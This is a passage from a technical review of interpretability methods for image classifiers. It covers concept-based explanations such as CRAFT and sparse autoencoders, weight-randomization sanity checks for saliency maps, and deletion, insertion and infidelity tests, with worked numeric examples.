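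Achtibat and colleagues then switched off, one after another, the 20 channels that contributed most in the watermark's region. The network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had helped but wasn't necessary. They also looked for other classes that used these channels, and found that one channel contributed to "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", whose training pictures had similar watermarks. The same channel contributed to "puma" and "spiderweb", where it responded to whiskers and webs. Deleting it could therefore damage legitimate predictions, which a single map of a safe could not have shown.

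CRP also partly answers Rudin's objection that maps for different classes can look the same. Four channels in another network responded to the buttons on a remote control. Two represented round buttons and counted towards "remote control", one represented keyboard keys and counted against it, and the fourth made no difference. For a laptop, the round-button channels counted against the class and the keyboard channel counted towards it.

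In a user study with 25 people per method, participants judged whether a black border had affected a prediction. They did better with CRP than with LRP, Grad-CAM, SHAP or Integrated Gradients, although they rated CRP's explanations as the least clear.

### Splitting activations into parts

One channel may respond to several unrelated things, and one feature may be spread over several channels. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, therefore look for combinations of channels that tend to be active together:

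1. Collect images that the network assigns to one class, and cut them into crops.
2. Record each crop's activations in a late layer, averaged over positions, as one row of a table A.
3. Find two smaller tables, U and W, with no negative numbers, such that A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. This is non-negative matrix factorization.
4. Vary the amounts at random and measure how much the class score changes.
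5. Apply an attribution method to the amount of a concept, to map where in the image it came from.

Suppose a layer has three channels, and the crops come from pictures of buses. One crop shows a wheel, another shows a window, and a third shows both.

| Crop | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Amount of P | Amount of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
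| Both | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The concepts P = (2, 1, 3) and Q = (1, 2, 3) reproduce the table exactly. Every channel is active in every crop, so no single channel means "wheel" or "window". But P appears only in crops with a wheel, and Q only in crops with a window, so a person would name them "wheel" and "window".

Suppose the rest of the network computes the "bus" logit as channel 1 − 2 × channel 2 + channel 3. One unit of P adds 2 − 2 + 3 = 3, and one unit of Q adds 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. For the crop that shows both, the logit is 3, and all of it comes from the wheel.

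CRAFT's own measure of importance is the total Sobol index. To compute it, CRAFT repeatedly multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, then calculates the share of the variation in the output that involves each concept. In this example the index is 1 for the wheel and 0 for the window.

Fel and colleagues applied CRAFT to a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network had labelled "shovel". An ordinary attribution map highlighted regions of the picture without explaining the mistake. CRAFT's two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people with shovels. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT can split it into simpler ones by taking the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorizing their activations in an earlier layer.

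CRAFT scored higher than every attribution method in two of three tasks on a benchmark that measures how well explanations help people predict a classifier's outputs. In the third task, which involved two species of fox, none of the methods helped.

### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 replaces the factorization with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and reconstructs the vector from that list. Each position in the list is a candidate feature. The list is longer than the vector because a network may represent more features than it has neurons by assigning them to overlapping directions. SAEs also scale to very large datasets more easily than non-negative factorization.

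Attribution can then link these features to pixels. *SALVE* (2025) uses gradient-based maps to locate SAE features in a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer. The maps for two features highlighted a church and a springer spaniel. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the features are meaningful, but it is only weak evidence of what each feature represents, since a feature for spaniels and one for brown fur could produce very similar maps.

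Locating a feature is harder in a Vision Transformer, because attention moves information between patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature they named "Despair". It was most active at a patch of bare floor, but attribution traced the activity to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They judged by eye that about 14% of the features they checked in one late layer were active in places that didn't match their causes. When they added patches to a blank image, most important first, patches ranked by attribution restored a feature's activity better than patches ranked by how active the feature had been there. Someone who names features by where they are active could therefore name some of them wrongly.

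Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, made the features part of the network. They inserted an SAE into a B-cos network, so that later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction and can't use anything it leaves out. Like the B-cos layers, the SAE's encoder adds no constants, so the contributions sum exactly at both stages:

logit = Σ contributions of the features

activity of a feature = Σ contributions of the pixels

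FaCT reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%. In one example, the network mistook a basketball game for volleyball, and its ordinary B-cos maps didn't show why. FaCT showed that features for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both classes. Removing features in order of their contributions lowered the logit faster than removing them in the order given by gradients or Sobol indices.

### The names come from people

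None of these methods produces names for the features it finds. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names they use in CRP, such as "red spot", rest on their "subjective understanding" of the example images. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in CRAFT. They add that some concepts are hard to label and that this could encourage confirmation bias.

In TCAV, the user chooses the name first, but Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that the vector need not match it. If the striped examples also tend to be red, the vector may represent both. If the stripes are always on the left, it may represent "stripes on the left". Vectors for the same concept in different layers can also affect the output differently, so a score from one layer may not describe the whole network. In a skin-cancer classifier, vectors that mixed concepts together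 made the TCAV results impossible to interpret, and a different choice of negative examples substantially changed what a vector meant. Nicolson and colleagues still consider TCAV useful, and recommend testing several layers and checking whether related concepts have the expected relationships.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports that explanations depend heavily on the dataset that supplies the examples. Many of the concepts were harder for a model to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, which makes it doubtful that a network would rely on them.

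Decent evidence suggests that people can find meaning in automatically discovered features. Fel and colleagues showed people five crops from one class, four of which shared a CRAFT concept. Machine-learning experts picked the odd one out 70% of the time and non-experts 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable features were, and FaCT's features scored much higher than the channels of a B-cos network. Maps of the pixels that activated a feature also helped, raising the score of one early-layer feature, for upward-facing curves, by 2.5 points on a five-point scale. But these studies measured whether the examples seemed to belong together, and people can agree that they do while giving the feature the wrong name.

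Software can suggest names for features, but it doesn't settle which name is right. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a program that matches features to common English words. It named one feature "rugby", which the researchers had described as a person with a shirt, and another "flexible", which they had described as limbs. The researchers had picked each name as the best of the program's top three suggestions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses a more direct method, which gives a vision-language model a blank white image, artificially activates one feature, and has the model describe the image. The description then depends on the feature's effect instead of on what its example images have in common. But it is still the language model's interpretation, and a classifier may use the feature differently.

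The best way to check a feature's name is to use it to predict something new. Lapuschkin and colleagues' explanation that the horse classifier relied on a watermark is convincing because it correctly predicted that adding the watermark to a picture of a Ferrari would make the classifier label it a horse. Most published feature names have not been tested this way.

### The same activations can split in different ways

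In the bus example, P and Q are not the only answer. The concepts R = (1, 0, 1) and S = (0, 1, 1) also reproduce the table exactly, without negative numbers. The wheel crop is 2R + S, the window crop is R + 2S, and the crop with both is 3R + 3S. One unit of R adds 2 to the logit and one unit of S subtracts 1. For the crop that shows both:

| Decomposition | Contributions to the logit | Total | Sobol indices |
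|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 3 and 0 | 3 | 1 and 0 |
| R and S | 6 and −3 | 3 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

With P and Q, one concept explains everything and the other is irrelevant, while with R and S, one concept counts for the class and the other against it. The factorization minimises only the reconstruction error, which is zero for both pairs, so it gives no reason to prefer either. A person might prefer P and Q because they are easier to name, but that preference is based on plausibility.

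Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT isn't guaranteed to give a unique answer, but report that its results varied little between runs. SAEs vary much more. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained each method several times on the same activations from DINOv2, a pretrained Vision Transformer, changing only the random starting point. They paired the features from different runs as well as possible and averaged the similarity of the pairs, where 1 means identical.

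| Method | Similarity between runs | Variation in the activations that it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE (TopK) | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Semi-non-negative factorization | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex non-negative factorization | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

They interpret a similarity of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the features recur and half are new. The average could also mean that most features recur in an altered form. Either way, two people who analyse the same network with a standard SAE could get quite different lists of features.

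The archetypal SAE, their solution, requires each feature's direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations. This makes it about as stable as the factorizations without losing accuracy. But a stable method can still be consistently wrong, so the team also made collages of four objects and checked whether single features could detect each object. The relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94–96% of the time, compared with 81–83% for the standard one. The gap is meaningful, though the test was fairly easy. The team set the number of features to the number of objects, which nobody knows for a real network, and a feature that was never active would have scored between 56% and 80%.

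### Scores for concepts are still attributions

An explanation that uses concepts instead of pixels still has to estimate how much each one mattered. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats this step as a general form of attribution, so the problems with pixel attribution can return. TCAV relies on the gradient of a logit, so it is vulnerable to noise and to saturation, which can make S zero for a concept that the prediction depends on. CRP uses LRP's rules, and it is unclear whether those rules divide relevance correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't require the features to be pixels, so complete and linear scores for concepts could fail in the same way.

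Still, some scores are better than others. When Fel and colleagues removed CRAFT's concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with Sobol indices than with TCAV scores. But a Sobol index can't be negative. In the bus example, S counts against the class but has an index of 0.2, and a user who saw only the index could easily mistake S for supporting evidence. The maps that locate concepts also depend on the attribution method. Han and colleagues got better results with AttnLRP than with Integrated Gradients, SHAP or plain gradients. FaCT avoids approximation by building the sums into the network, but its weights still change with the image, so a feature's contribution may not equal the effect of removing it.

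A direct test is to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such interventions are particularly relevant for vision models, because a feature's example images can look coherent without showing that the feature influences what the model does. Achtibat and colleagues ran such a test by switching off the watermark channels. CRP had traced part of the score for "safe" to those channels, but the network still recognised the safe without them.

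## Does the map change when the model changes?

If an attribution map explains a particular network, replacing that network with a different one should usually change the map. This is easy to check by overwriting the network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea in 2018, and several popular methods failed them. Later work has confirmed part of their result but has also shown that the tests are easy to misread.

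### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The model randomization test compares two maps of the same image, one from the trained network and one from a copy with some or all of its weights randomized. Adebayo and colleagues made these copies in two ways. In the cascading version, they started with the layers nearest the output and kept randomizing layers until the whole network was random. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomized in 17 stages. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

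In the label randomization test, researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. It could do this only by memorising images, so it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

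They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- Rank correlation with signs, which orders the pixels from the most negative score to the most positive and compares the two orders.
- Rank correlation without signs, which orders them by the size of the score only.
- SSIM (structural similarity index), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches.
- HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), which compares the directions of the edges in each part of the map.

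All four were close to zero when the team compared an ordinary map with random noise.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. But Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than its reputation suggests, because its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those from the methods that failed.

Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed at any stage, even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed too. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for an untrained network and one trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. When networks were trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted parts of the image that would look plausible to a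 viewer.

In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many stages of randomization, and similarity scores that ignore signs stayed high. But the rank correlation that takes signs into account fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps looked the same even though their positive and negative attributions had been scrambled.

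### Why an untrained network draws edges

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most and were also the least sensitive to randomization. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though any edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

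They explained part of this with a very small network. It slides one 3-by-3 filter w over the image x, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results:

score = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel is then:

∂score / ∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

The weights w are the same everywhere, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine positions around it are active. In a uniform region, the positions are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some may be active and others inactive.

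A single row of pixels shows the effect. Take a filter with the arbitrary weights (1, −3, 1), and suppose the row continues unchanged at both ends:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −9 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

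The gradient map is blank except where dark meets bright, although nobody has trained the filter to find edges. Some filters don't behave this way. If all the weights are positive, for example, every position is active and the map is flat. But a random filter usually has weights of both signs.

Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deep networks. It would explain why even the maps from methods that pass the test don't become pure noise. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the SmoothGrad map of the bird comes to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector as the weights become random.

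### Why guided backpropagation barely depends on the weights

Guided backpropagation does much worse than the plain gradient, and edges alone don't explain why. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the method partly reconstructs the input image in a way unrelated to the network's decision. They reach the same conclusion about DeconvNet, an older method that also discards negative signals during the backward pass.

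A toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose a patch has two pixels and a layer has two copies of each of four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The output adds the responses of the first copies and subtracts those of the second, so the score and its gradient are zero for every image.

For the patch (2, 0), the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active. Guided backpropagation discards the copies that the output subtracts, because their gradients are negative, and adds up the active ones that remain:

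(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

For the patch (0, 2), the active filters are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which add up to the patch itself. Guided backpropagation therefore reproduces the image even though the network ignores it. The map would be the same for a second class that subtracts the first copy of each filter and adds the second. With many random filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces any patch, because the filters that respond to it point in its direction on average. In the plain gradient, the positive and negative signals tend to cancel.

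Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that most methods that modify backpropagation, including some versions of LRP, are insensitive to the later layers. Their explanation is clearest for LRP rules that count only positive contributions. Each step back through the network then multiplies the relevance by a table of numbers that are never negative, and many such multiplications push different starting points towards the same result. Suppose the relevance starts as (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another, and every layer multiplies it by the table [[2, 1], [1, 2]]:

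| | Start | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 4) | (14, 13) |
| Second class | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 5) | (13, 14) |

After three layers the two maps are almost the same, so a user can learn almost nothing about the class from them. LRP's ε-rule avoids this problem because it keeps negative contributions.

### Integrated Gradients and the missing signs

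An earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that trained and untrained networks produce similar maps, both by eye and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected in *A Note about* (2018) and traced this similarity for their method to two choices in the analysis.

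One was to include black pixels, which always score zero when the baseline is black. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, so two maps of the same digit share most of their zeros. If half of the values are zero in both maps and the rest are random, the rank correlation is above 0.8. With 80% shared zeros, it would be about 0.98.

The other was to ignore the signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps fell to 0.0. When they ignored the signs but left out the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation arises because the method multiplies by the pixel values, so bright pixels tend to get larger scores than dim ones even if the gradients are random. Pairs of maps made by multiplying the digits by random numbers had an average correlation of 0.424.

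Rescaling the maps for display also hid the fact that their total score shrank towards zero as the weights became random.

Adebayo and colleagues responded to the objection in the later paper by reporting the correlation both with and without signs. The two sides agree on most of the facts. Integrated Gradients produces numbers that depend on the network, but a picture that shows only their magnitude may look much the same for any network. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and they say they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

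In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the multiplication by leaving it out and displaying only the averaged gradient. The maps of an Inception network then looked random from the third stage of randomization, and their SSIM with the originals was almost half that of the standard version. In a language model that classified film reviews, Integrated Gradients was sensitive to the weights with or without the multiplication. The team had summed the scores over each word's vector, and positive and negative values probably cancelled in the sum.

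They recommend looking at maps both with and without the multiplication, which is a good way to find out how much of a map comes from the photograph. However, the version without it isn't necessarily the better explanation, because it loses completeness and measures sensitivity instead of contribution.

### Does the choice of images decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defend guided backpropagation. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network has to use the digit, and an untrained one can hardly respond to anything else, so their maps may agree even if the method is working properly. ImageNet photographs often have a similar problem, since most show one object near the centre.

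They express this with a causal graph. The task T determines both the trained model M and the images X, and the map S depends on the model and the image:

T → M → S and T → X → S

They argue that the task confounds the comparison, so a fair test should average over several tasks:

effect of the model on the map of x = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x)

The original test compares a model trained on task t (Mₜ) with a random model (M′) on the same image, so "confounding" isn't quite the right word for the task's effect. The task changes how far the trained model's behaviour differs from the random model's. Even so, a test on one task can't establish that a method ignores the model on every task.

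Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network's correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided backpropagation maps of this network differed clearly from those of an untrained one, even for intact digits. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to name.

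They also made pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. One picture came from five classes that determined the label, and the other from five irrelevant classes. After training, the network was about 77% accurate. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for an untrained network and for one not yet trained on this task covered both pictures.

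These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The evidence consists of example images without similarity scores, so it doesn't show how reliable the method is. It also doesn't overturn the original finding that, on ordinary pictures with one main object, guided backpropagation gave the same map for a trained network and an untrained one. A bone X-ray is this kind of image. The method seems able to show which of two separate objects a network uses, but its sharp outlines make it look much more informative than that.

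### How much should a faithful map change?

Many researchers then used the test to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change in the map is better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned this practice in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* because guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP rank low on the randomization test but beat the gradient in a test that blurs the highlighted regions and measures the effect on the output. They found two reasons to distrust the ranking.

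The similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains this factor, where A and B are patches of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant:

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

If the two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero, so the covariance factor in SSIM is tiny. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the expected covariance isn't negative, uncorrelated maps have the lowest expected SSIM of any pair with the same means and variances. A program that filled every map with fresh random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect score on the test. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the gradient's success may come from that noisiness rather than from sensitivity to the model.

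The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The network's output is g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which stay intact, and g is the upper layers, which are randomized. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, g can't either, so a faithful map must leave that pixel blank before and after the randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 network and randomized the rest five times. In the LRP maps, plain surfaces such as a lake and grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed visible.

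Strong activations also tend to remain important when the weights above them are randomized. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two sets with the same number of inputs, and the activations in one set are at least ten times stronger than those in the other. If the strong set makes a positive contribution, Binder and colleagues' formula implies that the weak set contributes more at most about 3% of the time. Regions that strongly activate the last intact layer are therefore likely to dominate the output.

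In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, the output itself may survive. Locally, the score is approximately a sum:

f(x) = A(x; random weights) + B(x)

Suppose the skip connection contributes 8 to the score and the layer to be randomized contributes 2. If randomization changes the layer's contribution to −1, the score falls only from 10 to 7, so a faithful map should keep most of its pattern. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with their old values, and the LRP maps hardly changed.

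This is a good objection to treating every small change as a failure, but it doesn't explain guided backpropagation's worst result. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized every weight, which leaves no trained lower layers to preserve the pattern. The skip-connection example likewise applies to a single randomized layer. The cascading test randomizes the final classification layer first, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on ImageNet dropped to chance after that one step.

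Binder and colleagues accept that a change in the model should change the explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on a map, but not which of two methods that pass is better.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix these problems in three ways, one of which was to randomize layers from the input upwards. This destroys the strong low-level activations first. With this change, all the methods they tested did better, including guided backpropagation, and the differences between them shrank.

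They also proposed a smooth version of the test, which averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison. This removes much of the speckle that improves a method's score under SSIM. As expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, the gradient and SmoothGrad did worse without the speckle, while guided backpropagation barely changed. On VGG-16, the largest gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains some of the original differences but probably not most of them.

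Their efficient version abandons similarity altogether. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy ξ, which is high if the scores are spread evenly over the bins and low if most of them fall into a few. The result is the relative increase after every weight has been randomized:

[ξ(random model's map) − ξ(trained model's map)] / ξ(trained model's map)

For example, if the trained model's scores are split evenly between two bins and the random model's among four, the entropies are ln 2 and ln 4, and the result is 1. A positive result is good because a random network should give a less informative map. The calculation needs only two maps per image, which is why *REPEAT* (2024) used it when testing uncertainty estimates for explanations.

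But the efficient version ignores where the scores are in the map. If the trained network's map highlights a bird and the random network's map highlights an equally large patch of sky with the same scores, the result is zero, although the map has changed completely. The efficient version also ranks the methods quite differently. Guided backpropagation rises above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method is consistently best. Hedström and colleagues included maps of random numbers as a control, and these maps should have come last. They scored lower than in the original test, but LRP's ε-rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes scored even lower.

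The team compared the tests by measuring how stable each test's results were under tiny changes to the images or weights, and how much they changed under large ones. The original test was not very reliable, and the smooth and efficient versions improved on it modestly. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across settings, the smooth version between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74.

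Another test changes the class instead of the model. It compares the map for the predicted class with the map for a randomly chosen one. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, attributes the test to Sixt and colleagues. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies it to satellite images, using SSIM to compare the maps. Attention rollout always fails because it ignores the class and so produces the same map for both. The test has the advantage of not needing a damaged network, but it shares SSIM's weakness with noise.

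Randomization remains a standard check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity, and recent papers use it in ways that are hard to compare:

- Jeanneret and colleagues applied the cascading test to their transformer with separate patches. The correlation fell below 0.5 when they randomized the classification layer and then levelled off. They infer that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which goes further than the test allows.
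- *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) explains why a network places two inputs close together or far apart. Randomizing one of four layers alone left a correlation of 0.92 between the maps, while randomizing any of the other three left about 0.1. Without knowing how much each change affected the distance, it is impossible to tell whether 0.92 is a failure or a correct result.
- *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers chosen at random and treats a lower correlation as better. Ten layers are a larger share of a small network than of a large one, which complicates comparisons between sizes.
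- *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original, smooth and efficient versions to Grad-CAM. All the scores were close to zero, whatever the network's accuracy, and the paper concludes that these tests don't suit Grad-CAM. It treats low scores as good in all three, although Hedström and colleagues designed the efficient version so that high scores are good.

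### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, so a user may want a map explaining the box's position as well as one explaining the class. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. They scored by eye how the maps changed when the detector's weights were randomized, using criteria such as whether the map still looked like an edge detector's output. A higher score means greater sensitivity to the weights, and adding SmoothGrad did not change any score.

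| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. Their evidence is thin, because they scored only 15 detections and tested only two basic methods. But the table shows that a method's result on one network may not carry over to another.

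Part of the reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two methods are identical on this detector. In Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that persisted when the weights were random. The pattern shifted across the image, but SSIM stayed high because the texture was similar.

The team also trained SSD on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and inaccurate boxes. None of the methods failed this label test, although for some objects the maps differed only in intensity and texture. The paper isn't consistent about what counts as a pass. It states that every method passes the weight test, but also that only EfficientDet-D0's explanations pass both tests.

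### What a pass and a fail establish

A failure is most informative when every weight is random. If the maps of a trained and an untrained network look the same for a certain kind of image, they are unsuitable for finding out what a network has learned from such images. That is a good reason not to use guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs and X-rays. The failure doesn't necessarily extend to other tasks, or to other ways of displaying the same scores, as the replies about paired photographs and missing signs showed. If only some layers are random, a similar map counts as a failure only if the output has changed enough that the map should have changed too.

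A pass establishes much less. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the numbers as a heat map. Any change to the weights would change the whole map, so the program would pass both tests with excellent scores, even though its maps would explain nothing. The gradient's pass shows that its maps depend on the weights, but not that they highlight the pixels the network relied on.

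The test is still worth running because it takes little compute and can rule a method out. It is most useful on the user's own network and images, with the maps displayed as the user will see them. But a larger change in the map doesn't mean that one method is more faithful than another, so choosing between methods that pass requires other evidence.

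## Does the output change when the highlighted pixels are removed?

Removal tests try to check directly whether the network relied on the pixels the map highlights. If the map is right, covering its highest-ranked pixels should lower the network's score faster than covering other pixels. It is hard to decide what to replace the covered pixels with, and this choice often determines which attribution method performs best.

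### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, wanted a test that doesn't depend on human judgement. Their deletion test works as follows:

1. Run the network on the whole image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour and record the probability again.
3. Continue down the ranking until no pixels are left.
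4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

For example, suppose an image has five patches, and a network gives the class a probability of 0.1 when all of them are missing. Patches A to E add 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 to that probability. One map ranks the patches A, B, C, D, E, and another ranks them E, A, C, B, D.

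| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Second map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

Each step covers a fifth of the image, so the area is 0.2 times the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values. For the first map, this is 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.32. The insertion scores are 0.68 for the first map and 0.50 for the second, so the first map does better on both tests.

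The insertion and deletion tests can disagree when patches interact, which is a good reason to run both. Suppose either patch A or patch B is enough for a probability of 0.9. A map that ranks A first and B last gets the same insertion score, 0.82, as a map that ranks them first and second, because restoring A alone brings the probability back to 0.9. Their deletion scores are different, at 0.82 and 0.34. If both patches are necessary, the maps have the same deletion score, 0.18, but their insertion scores are 0.18 and 0.66.

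On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE may have had an advantage because its masking procedure is similar to the tests.

### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score that also uses the sizes of the attributions. It treats the map φ as a prediction of how much the output will fall when someone subtracts a change δ from the image x:

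infidelity = average over δ of [Σᵢ δᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − δ))]²

The sum is the predicted fall, and the difference in the inner brackets is the actual fall. A lower score is better, and zero means the map predicted every change correctly.

The result depends on which changes the tester chooses. In the earlier example, f = a × b with a = b = 1, Integrated Gradients and SHAP attribute 1/2 to each input, while occlusion attributes 1 to each.

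| Inputs set to zero | Actual fall | Squared error of (1/2, 1/2) | Squared error of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| b only | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Occlusion gets the better score if the tester removes one input at a time, and the worse score if the tester removes both together. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that, once the scores are in matching units, the gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single pixels, occlusion for removing single pixels, and SHAP for a particular mixture of coalitions. If the test replaces the whole input with a baseline, every complete method is optimal. This result unifies the methods, as they say, but it also means that infidelity can't compare them neutrally. For images, they suggest removing random squares, because the neighbours of a single missing pixel reveal most of what it contained.

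### Pictures with holes

As Sundararajan and colleagues warned, the probability may also fall simply because the network has never been trained on pictures with holes.

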